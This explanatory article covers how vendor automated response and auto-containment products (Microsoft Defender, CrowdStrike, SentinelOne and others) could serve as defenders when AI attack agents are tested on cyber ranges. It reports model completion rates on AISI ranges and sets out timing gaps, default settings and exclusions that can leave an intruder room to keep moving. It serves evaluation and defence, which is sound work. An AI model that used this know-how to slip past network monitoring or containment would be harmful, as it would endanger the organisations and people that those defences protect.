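# Vendor Automated Response and Auto-Containment as the Defender in Tests of AI Attack Agents

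## What is automated response, and why test AI attackers against it?

In computer security, automated response is any defensive action that software takes without a person approving it. The software may cut a laptop off from the company network, lock a user's account or stop a running program, and staff may learn of it only afterwards. Companies buy this software to protect against human intruders. Some researchers now also use it as the defender in tests of AI attack agents, which are AI models that use tools to plan and carry out a network intrusion with little or no human direction.

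### How an intrusion spreads, and who is watching

A company network connects staff laptops to servers that hold the shared files, the customer database and the email. One or more central servers check passwords and determine what each user may open, so whoever controls those servers controls nearly everything else. Security staff call each laptop or server on the network an endpoint.

Intruders rarely start on the machine they want. They get into whichever one they can, often an ordinary employee's laptop, and look from there for a password or weakness that lets them into the next one. They repeat this until they reach the data or the central servers. This is called lateral movement. It takes time, and each step leaves traces, which gives the defender a chance to interrupt it.

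The basic tool for seeing those traces is EDR, endpoint detection and response: software on each endpoint that records activity, raises alerts and can act on them. The activity records go by the name of telemetry. XDR, extended detection and response, joins EDR with signals from identity, email, network and cloud systems, so that an odd program on a laptop and an odd login on a server ten minutes later can appear as one event. The joining matters because a single trace is usually weak evidence. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite an analysis of about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors, whose authors concluded that alerts on single steps do not give a product enough confidence to act. (Prinos and Brush work at Horizon3.ai, a company that sells an automated attack tool for testing networks, and they ran that tool against Microsoft's XDR product.)

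A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches alerts and responds to intrusions. Many SOCs also use security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which runs response steps across several security tools. SOAR software follows playbooks, which are written sequences of response steps and conditions, such as "if a laptop raises a high-severity alert, isolate it, reset the user's password and open a ticket". Guidance from the Australian and US cyber agencies, quoted by SecurityWeek, says playbooks "combine incident response and business continuity plans to determine automatic actions". Business continuity plans are included because a response that stops the business can do as much harm as the intruder.

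In its guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that SOAR performs automated response and SIEM, the older kind of platform that collects and analyses logs, does not. EDR and XDR products can now respond automatically too, without a separate SOAR product. In Prinos and Brush's lab, Microsoft's software isolated machines and contained user accounts on its own.

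### One intrusion, followed through an alert, a block and a containment

At an imaginary firm of 300 people, an accounts clerk opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice, then goes home and leaves the laptop running. It is 18:50 on a Friday. The attachment starts a hidden program, and by 19:05 the intruder behind it has found the password of an IT administrator who once repaired the laptop. At 19:20 the intruder logs in to the file server as the administrator, and at 19:40 begins copying customer records.

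Suppose the firm's EDR only raises alerts. At 18:51 the SOC's queue receives an alert that a document has launched an unusual program, but nothing on the network changes. If an analyst reads it at once and pulls the laptop off the network, the intrusion ends there, but if nobody reads it until Monday, the records are gone. Even a staffed SOC can miss such an alert, because the queue is long and nearly all of it is noise. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of SOC logs in which analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these, or roughly two to thirteen a day, were tied to true attacks.

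Prevention, by contrast, blocks a single action, such as a program launch, as it happens. With prevention on and working, the hidden program never starts at 18:50. But an intruder who already has some access to the laptop keeps it after the block and can try again. The software must also decide instantly, using only the evidence from that action, and a mistaken block stops a legitimate program that somebody needs for work.

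Containment cuts a suspected machine or account off from the rest of the network after detection. Suppose prevention missed the program, and by 19:06 the product has gathered enough signs to isolate the laptop and disable the administrator's account. The intruder keeps the laptop and whatever is on it but loses access to the rest of the network. If the product had waited until 19:25 and isolated only the laptop, the intruder would already have been on the file server. Containment can therefore work as designed and still fail to stop the intrusion if it comes too late or isolates the wrong machine.

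Automated response can also isolate a machine that isn't compromised. If that machine is a clerk's laptop, one person loses an evening's work, but if it is the file server, 300 people have to stop working. These products therefore have an automation level, a setting that determines which actions a product takes alone and which wait for approval. At 19:06 on a Friday, with nobody on duty, a product that waits for approval is no more useful to the firm than an alert.

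The same distinctions apply to the wider range of responses that vendors and governments are considering. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* (2026) summarises a joint post in which two British government bodies named blocking traffic flows, quarantining suspicious processes and revoking user access as responses that AI could help automate. Stopping one process leaves the intruder's other means of access in place, while revoking an account's access can remove several at once.

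### A test range with nobody defending it

One of those two bodies is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Many of its early tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. They are easy to grade because a computer only has to compare strings. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) explained why these challenges fall short. A typical one is a handful of Linux containers that can all see one another, with little to explore and no false trails. He also said it is very hard to find a challenge that models good defensive monitoring, although an agent's ability to avoid getting caught is "probably the first thing" he would want to check.

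AISI responded by building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises. Ghanem wanted them to include Windows machines, separate network segments and defensive tools that would show whether an agent was setting off alarms. He also thought defenders could learn from the logs what an AI intruder looks like. Such ranges are scarce because, he said, the people who can build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges are used to train humans and often cover one weakness at a time.

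AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts with access to the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent's objective as taking sensitive data out of a protected internal database, through a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole chain would take a human expert about 20 hours.

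In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions of the range by a model. Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These rates depend partly on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each run can use. The limit was 100 million, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached it.

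AISI said that the range had no active defenders or defensive tooling and did not penalize models for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

The test has no penalty for raising alerts, so two agents that complete all 32 steps receive the same score, even if one would have raised three alerts on a monitored network and the other three thousand. In the imaginary firm, the noisier agent might have lost access to the laptop at 18:52. But a noisy run doesn't prove that the model could not have been quiet, since the test gave it no reason to be. The completion rates are therefore very weak evidence, in either direction, of how the same model would fare against a product that isolates machines.

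Besides realism, AISI wanted defenders because it expected that, as models improve, environments without defences would "no longer be challenging enough" to separate the most capable models from one another or to show a trend. Two models that finish every run get the same score, even if one is more capable. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that support a similar view. The AI attack agent succeeded at between 41% and 100% of its targets across ranges without a defender, and at between 0% and 55% when the researchers added an AI defender to some of those ranges.

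In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still described the institute's ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. A later and harder range, Zero Energy, ran automated endpoint protection but had no security operations centre (SOC) behind it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

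### Choosing a defender

Anyone who wants to fill the empty seat has several candidates, and none of them is good on every count.

| Defender | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest: computing and model use only | High | Low: nothing reacts to the intruder |
| Passive monitoring | Low to moderate: sensors, plus work to score the alerts | High | Partial: records what a SOC could have seen, but stops nothing |
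| Fixed script | Low once written | High | Low to moderate: covers only what its author foresaw |
| Vendor automation | Moderate: licences, and a full reset between runs | Moderate: the product's behaviour can shift | High for the software, with no people behind it |
| AI defender | Moderate: a second model's running costs | Low to moderate: varies by run and by model | Uncertain: depends on who would deploy such an agent |
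| Human team | High: skilled staff for every hour of every run | Low: people learn and tire | Highest |

The tests in the top row are cheap enough to repeat many times. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run on its ranges at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts cost about $850. Passive monitoring adds little to that cost and would solve the scoring problem, because testers could count alerts. But it would not show whether an agent notices and adapts when its laptop is suddenly cut off from the network, which is a large part of what testers want to know.

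The test's builders might instead write a fixed script that responds to the attacker, such as a rule that isolates any machine after its third alert. Every model would face the same rule, so their results would be easy to compare, and the test would probably regain some of the difficulty that AISI fears losing. But because the builders invented the defence, beating it is only weak evidence that a model could beat the defences companies have bought.

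At the other end, the defender is a human team, usually in an exercise such as Locked Shields, a live-fire event for teams from NATO states and their allies. Computer Weekly reports that 16 teams in the latest edition protected real industrial equipment while under attack. Nobody could run such an event ten times for each new model, and by the third run the defenders would know the range. An AI defender doesn't need a human team, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that it will keep pace with attackers because both sides benefit from the same improvements in AI. But the attacker's score then measures the gap between two models, so it changes when the defending model changes, even if the attacker stays the same.

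### The appeal of vendor automation

An AI attack agent that breaks into a real company is likely to face a leading vendor's automated defenses rather than a script from a research lab. The six companies that the research firm Gartner ranks as leaders in endpoint protection, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, hold 57.7% of the enterprise market, according to figures cited by Prinos and Brush. Earlier tests with automated defenders mostly used open-source tools that follow rules written by their operators. Prinos and Brush describe the leading commercial products as now containing components that act by themselves, alongside those rules or in place of them.

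Another reason to test automated response is its speed. Horizon3.ai's attack tool takes one to two hours to complete a run against Prinos and Brush's eight-machine lab. A defence that depends on an analyst finding the right entry in a queue of tens of thousands may not start in that time, whereas automated response acts on its own detections without waiting for anyone to read them. If AI makes intrusions faster, automated response is the part of the defence with the best chance of keeping up.

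It also needs no staff during the test, so researchers can run it at night and as often as their budget allows. A company does need staff to use it. iStart's *Security agencies team up in enterprise cybersec push* reports that the Australian and US agencies wrote that SIEM and SOAR are not "set and forget" tools, and that implementing them takes highly skilled people and continuing funding. Somebody has to choose the settings, release the machines that the software isolated by mistake, and clean up the ones it isolated correctly.

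If an organisation's analysts work only office hours, its only defence from Friday evening to Monday morning is what its security products do automatically. A test against vendor automation alone comes close to that organisation's real situation during those hours, but it leaves out the people who would respond at an organisation with a night shift.

Researchers who test against a real product give up some control over the experiment. Prinos and Brush found that the autonomous behaviour of Microsoft's software varied during their evaluation, so two runs with the same settings did not necessarily face the same defence. They could not inspect the software to find out why, because the response logic of these products is proprietary.

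## How does security software get from an alert to an isolated machine?

In August 2026, Microsoft published a timeline of an intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. After an employee opened a malicious file, two of Microsoft's detection engines raised alerts within the same second, at 09:23:20. At 09:25:02 the software selected isolation as the response. It began isolating the employee's machine at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28, after which the machine could exchange traffic only with Microsoft's management service. QNET's staff took no action during the 128 seconds from alert to isolation.

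The software spent 102 of those seconds linking the alerts and working out what kind of attack they pointed to. After a 14-second gap, isolating the machine took another 12 seconds.

Microsoft picked this case to promote a new feature, so it probably shows the software near its best. The 128 seconds also start at the first alert, and the intruder may have been active for most of an hour by then, or for almost no time. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file and its first contact with the intruder's server between 08:30 and 09:22, but a table in the same post puts the first program that the file launched at about 09:23:20.

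### From telemetry to a verdict

The QNET timeline covers the middle of a longer chain. Security software first collects telemetry and detects suspicious activity in it. It groups related alerts into an incident, estimates how likely the incident is to be a real attack, chooses an action and enforces it. Later a person or a timer releases the machine.

The software cannot act on activity that it has no record of. The QNET isolation came from Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature. Microsoft says the feature uses records from endpoints, user accounts, email, collaboration tools and cloud applications. Separate Microsoft products supply most of these records and carry out the response. According to Microsoft, customers need Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product, before the software can contain a machine. To turn off an account held on the company's own password-checking servers, they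 also need a Defender for Identity sensor on those servers. A test range with only the endpoint product is therefore a poor guide to how the software would respond at a company that runs the whole suite.

A detection is a match between telemetry and a rule or trained model, and it produces an alert. The software then groups related alerts. At the imaginary firm, it would link the strange program on the clerk's laptop with the administrator's login to the file server half an hour later.

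Microsoft's other automatic feature, automated investigation and response (AIR), groups alerts and machines in a simpler way. According to Microsoft, AIR adds new alerts from a machine to the investigation already running on it, and adds other machines if the same threat appears on them. If the investigation would expand to ten or more machines, a person must first approve the expansion. A mistaken verdict would do the most damage at that scale, but the delay also helps an intruder most when the intrusion has really spread that far.

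Microsoft requires at least 99% confidence before attack disruption acts. It defines confidence as precision, so when a detector fires, it must be right at least 99 times in 100, measured on real customer data. Because nearly all single alerts are noise, meeting that standard depends heavily on grouping alerts.

Precision reflects false alarms but not missed attacks. If a detector fires 100 times during 1,000 intrusions and is correct in 99 cases, its precision is 99%, but it has missed 901 intrusions. Microsoft's figure therefore doesn't measure how likely the software is to stop an intruder. A strict threshold can also delay the response, because the software may need a second or third sign before it acts. When an AI attack agent finishes a run without any machine being isolated, the software may still have raised many alerts, none strong enough to trigger a response.

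SentinelOne, a US security company, leaves more of this to its customers. Its agent, the program it installs on each endpoint, can classify a threat as malicious or suspicious. According to Guardz's *Mitigation and Threat Actions*, a support article based on SentinelOne documentation from August 2024, the agent deals with threats automatically if the customer has set the policy to "Protect", but takes no automatic action under "Detect".

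### Choosing an action and enforcing it

At QNET, Microsoft's software chose to isolate a machine because the evidence pointed to malicious code already running on that machine alone, with no attempt to move to others. SentinelOne customers make most of this choice in advance by selecting actions in a policy.

CrowdStrike describes isolation in Falcon, its EDR platform, mainly as a tool for administrators. In the company's *How to Network Contain an Endpoint with Falcon Endpoint Protection*, an analyst reads the detections on a machine, presses a button and confirms. Customers can also build a workflow that isolates the machine without the analyst. A range with Falcon installed but no such workflow might produce good alerts without isolating any machines.

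Isolation works much the same way in all three products. Software on the machine blocks its network traffic but leaves a link to the vendor open, so that staff can still investigate the machine and later reconnect it. CrowdStrike says this should take a few seconds, unless the machine is offline, when the command stays pending. Administrators can list other addresses that the machine may still reach. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* says that Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline machine for up to three days.

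None of this works on a machine that doesn't run the vendor's software. For those machines, Microsoft has a separate action called "contain device", which makes every protected Windows machine block traffic to and from the suspect one. The instruction can take up to five minutes to reach them all. In a test, researchers may start the AI attack agent on a dedicated machine they have connected to the range. If that machine has no EDR, the defender cannot isolate it and can only have the protected machines block it.

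Microsoft dates automatic isolation to May 2026 in the release note *(Preview) Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026), and its August post limits the feature to workstations. Microsoft points out that a business can't casually switch off the central servers that check passwords, because it depends on them. On those servers, Defender blocks only particular kinds of traffic in particular directions, so the server keeps working while the intruder loses some routes out of it.

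### What each action leaves the intruder

The table lists the main actions in order of reach, from a single program to an account that works across the whole network.

| Action | What the software does | What the intruder may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | Ends a running program | The program's file, stolen passwords and anything else already running |
| Quarantine a file | Locks the file away in encrypted form | Whatever the file achieved before the software found it |
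| Remediate or roll back | Deletes the threat's files and changes, or restores an earlier snapshot | Copied data, stolen passwords and other machines |
| Isolate a machine | Blocks its traffic, except to the vendor and permitted addresses | Data on the machine, and every other machine already reached |
| Contain a machine | Makes protected machines refuse its traffic | Its internet connection, and routes to unprotected machines |
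| Contain an account | Makes protected machines refuse its remote logins and end its remote sessions | Other accounts, unprotected machines and code running under another name |
| Disable an account | Turns the account off where the organisation keeps it | Other accounts, and code already running on machines |

Stopping a process and quarantining its file are often enough for ordinary malware, where the malicious program is the whole threat, but they take only one tool away from an intruder who is deciding what to do next. Rolling back can restore files after a ransomware attack. However, SonicWall, which sells SentinelOne's agent inside its Capture Client product, warns in *Capture Client Threat Protection Auto-mitigation Actions* that a rollback can also erase legitimate work done since the last snapshot.

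A successful block can also mean that the machine is not isolated. According to SonicWall's *Capture Client Premier Administration Guide for Unified Management*, the automatic option disconnects a machine only if a threat has already run. If the security agent catches the file before it runs, it treats the threat as inactive and leaves the machine on the network. This makes sense for a stray download, but less so when an intruder already has another way into the machine.

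Microsoft's two account actions differ in where they take effect. "Disable user" turns the account off in the organisation's directory, the system that holds its accounts, so the account's owner loses access too. Microsoft warns that other automation can undo this. For example, a script that makes sure every current employee has a working account could switch the account the intruder was using back on. "Contain user" leaves the account active in the directory, but each protected machine refuses its remote logins and file access over the network and ends its open remote sessions, while letting ordinary traffic through where possible.

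Containing the account can therefore protect a machine even when the attack comes from an unmanaged computer. In an older case that Microsoft describes, intruders tried to encrypt a company's machines over the network from a device without Defender. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so the protected machines blocked the attempt. The intruders tried again later that day with other accounts, and Defender again prevented the encryption.

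A person usually has to lift these restrictions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes staff releasing a machine or re-enabling an account from the incident page once they have dealt with the threat. Microsoft also lifts account containment automatically within five days, and automatic isolation has a time limit too. Releasing a machine before cleaning it gives the intruder access to it again. In tests, a restriction left over from one run can weaken the attacker in the next.

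### Which Microsoft feature contains users?

Security software gets from an alert to an isolated machine through automatic attack disruption. In *Take response actions on a device*, Microsoft says that only attack disruption can contain a user. Staff can undo the containment but can't start it manually. AIR works on a smaller scale. It judges each piece of evidence malicious, suspicious or clean, and then takes steps such as quarantining a file, stopping a service or removing a scheduled task.

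Reports of experiments sometimes use "automated investigation and response" (AIR) for everything that Defender does unattended. Microsoft is also inconsistent about whether AIR isolates machines, since one of its training texts lists device isolation among AIR's actions. The documentation is clear that containing a user account is not an AIR action, so a test report that credits AIR with it names the wrong feature.

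The two features treat the automation level differently, which affects how a test is set up. According to Microsoft, AIR remediates at once on the "Full" setting, while on "Semi" an action can wait for a person to approve it. Microsoft says attack disruption acts without approval even on "Semi", so choosing that setting does not ensure that a person approves each containment. To exclude a group of machines from automatic containment, the customer has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises against for more than a few devices.

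### A published playbook, step by step

Customers who want a response that the vendor hasn't built in can write a playbook. Every playbook has a trigger that starts it, actions, and conditions that determine which actions run. Cisco's *SentinelOne - Disconnect Agent from Network*, a workflow for its XDR product, is a short published example. It uses SentinelOne to disconnect a suspect machine from the network.

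| Step | Part of the playbook | Waits for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst selects the workflow from a menu beside a machine's name, address or SentinelOne ID | Trigger | **Yes** |
| Check which kind of identifier the analyst supplied | Condition | No |
| If it is a name or an address, search SentinelOne for the machine | Action | No |
| If the search finds nothing, end the workflow | Condition | No |
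| Ask SentinelOne to disconnect the machine | Action | No |

The only wait is for an analyst to choose the workflow, and it has no time limit. The remaining steps run automatically, but on a Friday night at the imaginary firm the workflow would never start. The analyst also supplies all the judgement, since no step checks how serious the alert is or whether the machine is a server that 300 people depend on. The workflow does not change the user's account, and if the search fails, the machine stays connected.

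A playbook can instead start automatically. zamrintech's *How to Automatically Contain High-Severity Threats in CrowdStrike Falcon Using Fusion Workflows*, a personal blog post, sets one up in Fusion, the workflow tool in Falcon. The playbook runs on any new endpoint detection and checks its severity. Serious cases go straight to containment, and only less serious ones wait in a queue for a person to review. The outcome for an intruder therefore depends heavily on the severity label of the first alert.

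The trigger also limits how fast a workflow can respond. Fusion workflows can start on demand, on a schedule or when an event occurs, and CrowdStrike's *Fusion SOAR* gives one hour as the shortest interval for a schedule. An hourly playbook is useful for cleanup but will usually be too slow to contain an intruder who moves between machines in minutes.

CrowdStrike's *Build Falcon Fusion Workflows with Claude Code* (2026) warns that a complex playbook can load without an error and then do the wrong thing, for example because its author attached an action to the wrong branch. The loading check covers structure and syntax but cannot catch faulty logic. A custom playbook is therefore a doubtful defender in a test unless somebody has first watched it isolate a machine, because a mistake in the playbook would look like a success for the attacker.

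### AI investigators in the chain

Until recently, an alert that was too weak to trigger an automatic response had to wait for an analyst. Vendors now offer AI models that do part of the analyst's work. At the RSA security conference, CrowdStrike (2025) announced additions to its assistant, Charlotte AI, that let it draw conclusions without a human prompt and act on them within limits the security team sets in advance. The company calls this "bounded autonomy".

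SentinelOne reduced the need for human action in stages. In March 2026, SentinelOne (2026) released a feature that lets an analyst start an investigation with one click, after which its Purple AI gathers evidence and delivers a verdict. By June, an analyst no longer had to start the investigation. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026) reports that Purple AI begins when something crosses a threshold set by the customer, reaches a conclusion and moves to shut the threat down, while analysts can watch and step in. In August, SentinelOne (2026) announced that workflows would be able to start such an investigation at any point and use its verdict to choose the next step.

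These additions mostly change the steps between the telemetry and the final command to isolate a machine. A model can now investigate a weak alert at 18:51 on a Friday, when it might otherwise wait until Monday. A verdict based on evidence from several systems could replace a playbook's severity check, which reads one label. Attack disruption already used machine learning, including small language models, but Microsoft describes those as purpose-built detectors that it tests before release. A model that chooses which evidence to collect as it investigates is harder to test in advance.

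Vendors describe the result as both autonomous and under human control, and both can be true, depending on the settings. In *The Agentic SOC*, SentinelOne says that investigations run by themselves while the response stays within limits that the customer's team defines. The same product could therefore isolate a machine on the AI's verdict at one firm and only add the verdict to a queue at another. SentinelOne also quotes a customer who reports saving 40% to 50% of investigation time, which is good evidence that analysts find the tool useful but doesn't measure how often its verdicts are right.

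The AI investigator makes it harder to distinguish vendor automation from an AI defender in tests of AI attack agents. It could change the outcome of a run by reaching a different verdict on similar evidence, so comparing two attackers fairly may take more runs than it would against fixed rules.

### Seven minutes against five

The order of events matters as much as the actions, as an example with invented numbers shows. An AI attack agent starts work on the clerk's laptop at minute 0. The firm's software takes 4 minutes to detect the agent, 1 to choose a response and 2 to enforce it. The agent needs 5 minutes to reach each new machine.

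| Minute | Attacker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Begins on the laptop | Collects telemetry |
| 4 | Has found the administrator's password | Raises an alert |
| 5 | Logs in to the file server | Decides to isolate the laptop |
| 7 | Is working on the file server | Finishes isolating the laptop |
| 10 | Is due to reach a third machine | Has no further action planned |

The attacker reached the file server two minutes before the laptop went offline. If the attacker was controlling the server through the laptop, isolation cuts that connection and may end the intrusion. But if the attacker used those two minutes to set up a separate connection from the server, isolating the laptop doesn't stop them from reaching the third machine at minute 10.

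The arithmetic is easy to generalise. If detection, decision and enforcement take D, C and E minutes, and the attacker reaches a new machine every M minutes, then the number of further machines reached by the time the response takes effect is

(D + C + E) ÷ M, rounded down.

Here the chain takes 7 minutes and the attacker needs 5 to reach each new machine, so it reaches one. If the decision waits 20 minutes for a person's approval, the total rises to 26 minutes and the attacker reaches five machines. Keeping the attacker on the laptop requires a total under 5 minutes, and detection alone takes 4. Even with an instant decision, the total would be 6. With the decision and enforcement times unchanged, detection would have to take less than 2 minutes. If detection still took 4 minutes and isolation followed 128 seconds after the alert, as in the QNET timing, the total would be just over 6 minutes.

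Now suppose that at minute 7 the software contains the administrator's account as well as isolating the laptop. The file server ends the account's remote session, and the third machine rejects the account's login at minute 10. Containment comes too late to keep the attacker off the file server, but it can still protect the machines the attacker hasn't reached. Microsoft presents the two actions as complementary because isolating only the machine or only the user leaves gaps.

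Microsoft also offers a feature called predictive shielding, which it says looks for accounts with exposed passwords and restricts them before an intruder uses them. In the example, this would help only if the software detected the exposed password soon enough to act before minute 5. After that, it would be weaker than ordinary account containment because it blocks new sessions but doesn't end existing ones.

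Account containment fails if the attacker has a second account. During its two minutes on the file server, the attacker might find another administrator's password, and the software would have to detect and contain that account too. In an intrusion that Microsoft (2026) described in March, Defender blocked some of the intruder's accounts, but the intruder still held other privileged ones and later launched ransomware. A second round of automatic response then restricted more than a dozen compromised accounts and machines.

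## Do default settings match what organisations run?

The software in the last example could isolate the clerk's laptop only because its settings let it act without human approval. Vendors choose the default settings, and customers can usually change them. A researcher who installs a product in a lab and keeps the defaults is therefore testing a configuration that may differ from what companies run.

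Small companies that use Microsoft's software probably run the default settings. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, Defender for Business, the edition for smaller firms, applies full automation to every device, and customers can't change this. For other organisations, the default is a weaker guide to what they run. Larger customers can choose a level, older customers started with a different default, and some vendors leave machine isolation off until the customer turns it on.

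### What the vendors switch on

The table lists Microsoft's default settings for Defender. The attack surface reduction (ASR) rules in the last row block behaviours that intruders often rely on.

| Setting | Default | Limits | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation level | Full for customers who joined from 16 August 2020 | Older customers started on "Semi" | Microsoft, January 2026 |
| Machine isolation | Part of attack disruption, which runs unless the customer opts out | Workstations only, for a limited time | Microsoft, August 2026 |
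| Account containment | Part of attack disruption | Needs a recent enough version of the endpoint agent | Microsoft, undated |
| Central servers | Selective blocking in place of full isolation | Leaves ordinary traffic running | Microsoft, undated |
| Exclusions | Customers add accounts, groups of devices or network addresses | Microsoft advises against all of them | Microsoft, undated |
| ASR rules | One rule, against password theft, blocks; the rest are off | Customers turn on the others | Microsoft, undated |

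The automation level applies to a device group, a set of machines that an administrator manages together. The August 2020 default covers only customers who had not yet defined any groups, and Microsoft did not change the levels of existing groups. A company that sorted its machines into groups in 2019 may still run the level it chose then.

"Semi" covers three settings. The strictest requires a person to approve remediation of every file. Another requires approval only for files in core operating-system folders, and the third requires it for files anywhere outside temporary folders. An action that nobody approves within seven days lapses, and Microsoft treats it as rejected. If the imaginary firm used the strictest setting and nobody read the approval queue, a malicious file would stay where it was.

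SecurityWeek reported at the time that Microsoft moved to full automation because its malware detection had become more accurate, its investigation system had improved and customers could undo any remediation. From 16 February 2021 the company extended the new default to existing customers who had signed up for preview features, so an account's age only roughly indicates its automation level.

Attack disruption, the feature that isolates machines and contains accounts, has no ordinary setting to turn it off. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* tells customers who want to opt out to open a support case and explain why. Customers who opt out still receive the alerts, but the software takes no action. Having to ask support probably keeps most eligible customers on the default.

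The same page seems to conflict with Microsoft's setup guide, which says attack disruption needs no approval even on "Semi". The page mentions automatic containment of devices only under "Full", and it says the strictest "Semi" level requires approval for every remediation action. The guide is more likely to be right because it addresses the question directly, but a tester who plans to use "Semi" should first trigger a containment to check whether it runs without approval.

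Part of this system changed in September 2026. In *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), Microsoft told customers that AIR would stop running as a separate investigation and that its functions already ran inside the always-on antivirus. Protection stays on by default, but any playbook or script that starts an AIR investigation stops working. The notice does not mention the automation levels. Tests run before and after September may have faced slightly different products, even if both reports give the setting as "Full".

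Other vendors start from different places on machine isolation:

| Product | Isolation before the customer changes anything | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| ThreatDown | Automatic for new accounts, after suspicious activity of critical severity | Turn it off |
| Sophos | Off | Select "Device Isolation" in the policy |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | An analyst presses a button | Build a workflow that does it |
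| SentinelOne | Depends on the policy | Choose "Protect" and select disconnection as an action |

ThreatDown, the business brand of the security company Malwarebytes, is also extending automatic isolation in stages to existing accounts that already have two related settings turned on. As at Microsoft, new customers got the more aggressive default first, so a lab that opens a new account for a test will tend to get more automation than a long-standing customer has.

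Sophos' *Endpoint*, a help page from 2024, suggests why a vendor might leave isolation off by default. If a customer turns the option on, a computer cuts itself off from the network whenever its health status turns red, which can happen because of a detected threat, out-of-date software or a breach of company policy. A firm that fell behind on updates could therefore have a whole office of computers disconnected without any intrusion.

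"Default settings" in a test could mean a factory state, a vendor's recommendation, a reset or a copy of an existing policy. Avanet warns in its guide to the Sophos policy that the recommended settings leave some protections off, while according to a Sophos page, the reset button turns on everything except device isolation and the decryption of web traffic. In a CrowdStrike tool for managing Falcon, new policies start disabled, and the usual practice is to copy an existing policy and adjust it.

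### Full automation now, blocking rules in a month

Microsoft recommends full automation to every customer, but for most ASR rules it advises about 30 days in audit mode before the customer sets the rule to block. In audit mode, a rule records what it would have blocked but lets it happen.

The advice is consistent because the two features act on different evidence. Automated remediation acts after the software has examined a particular file and judged it malicious. An ASR rule blocks a behaviour without judging the program responsible, and legitimate software sometimes behaves in the same way. For example, the rule against password theft restricts access to the part of Windows that handles logins. Microsoft describes this rule as especially noisy, because many ordinary programs request credentials from that part of Windows.

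Another rule blocks programs that are too new or too rare to have a reputation. If a company updates an in-house application, the rule may block the new version until it gains a reputation. No software vendor could have found this out in advance, since nobody else runs the program.

Microsoft can do most of the testing for attack disruption itself by running new detectors in audit mode before releasing them. The effect of an ASR rule depends on each company's own software, such as its accounting package or a home-made script, so the company has to test the rule itself, which is in effect what the 30 days are for. A mistaken quarantine is also easier to repair than a mistaken block. Staff can restore a quarantined file, but if a rule blocks the payroll program on payday, the payments will be late by the time staff lift the block.

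Microsoft says customers can typically set three rules to block immediately, including the one against password theft, but it warns that another of the three can interfere with its own tool for managing company computers. For the remaining rules, it suggests a rollout to expanding "rings" of devices, starting with the rule that was triggered least often.

A company that follows all of this advice has automatic containment from the first day, but nearly all of its ASR rules are off or in audit mode for at least the first month. An AI attack agent targeting that company faces a defender that responds quickly but prevents comparatively little. A year later the same company might block much more, and both configurations are realistic for a Microsoft customer.

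Prinos and Brush quantified this cadence in their experiment by giving each change of setting a cost and allowing a total of 0.66 per round. Moving a rule from audit to block cost 0.20, because of the month of auditing and the work of sorting out false alarms, and switching a rule straight from off to block cost 0.33. A defender could therefore move at most three rules from audit to block in a round (3 × 0.20 = 0.60). If each round stood for one 30-day cycle, a company would need about seven months to move all 19 ASR rules in their catalogue from audit to block.

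The two researchers estimated the costs from Microsoft's published guidance, and a large security team could move faster. Any administrator would recognise that turning a rule off is the easy option when something breaks, and the model does reflect this by setting that cost at 0.02, a tenth of the cost of promoting a rule.

### Why companies move away from the defaults

CIAOPS's *Making Attack Surface Reduction Rules Actually Work in Microsoft 365* describes two habits among the IT consultancy's customers. Some firms set every rule to block, find that their business scripts fail, and then disable all the rules. Others leave the rules in audit mode indefinitely, waiting for someone to read the logs. This is one consultant's impression and not a count, but both habits fit the costs in Prinos and Brush's model. Both also leave a company with fewer working rules than it paid for.

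Organisations fear that containment, too, could halt the business. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to let software act alone, and cites its 99% precision figure to reassure them. At exactly 99%, a firm with ten automatic containments a year would expect one false containment per decade. If 10,000 such firms use the product, they would have about 1,000 false containments a year between them. A firm can reasonably accept that risk and still have heard of someone who lost a working day to a false containment.

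The average also hides differences between customers. Activity at a firm whose administrators run unusual scripts late at night looks more like an intrusion than activity at a firm whose staff only write documents, so the first firm's rate of mistakes could be higher than one in a hundred. Such a firm has good reason to exclude a few accounts or machines from automated response, including the most important ones, such as an administrator's account or a production server, which are also the ones an intruder most wants. A test range with no exclusions could therefore be harder to attack than the company it is meant to resemble.

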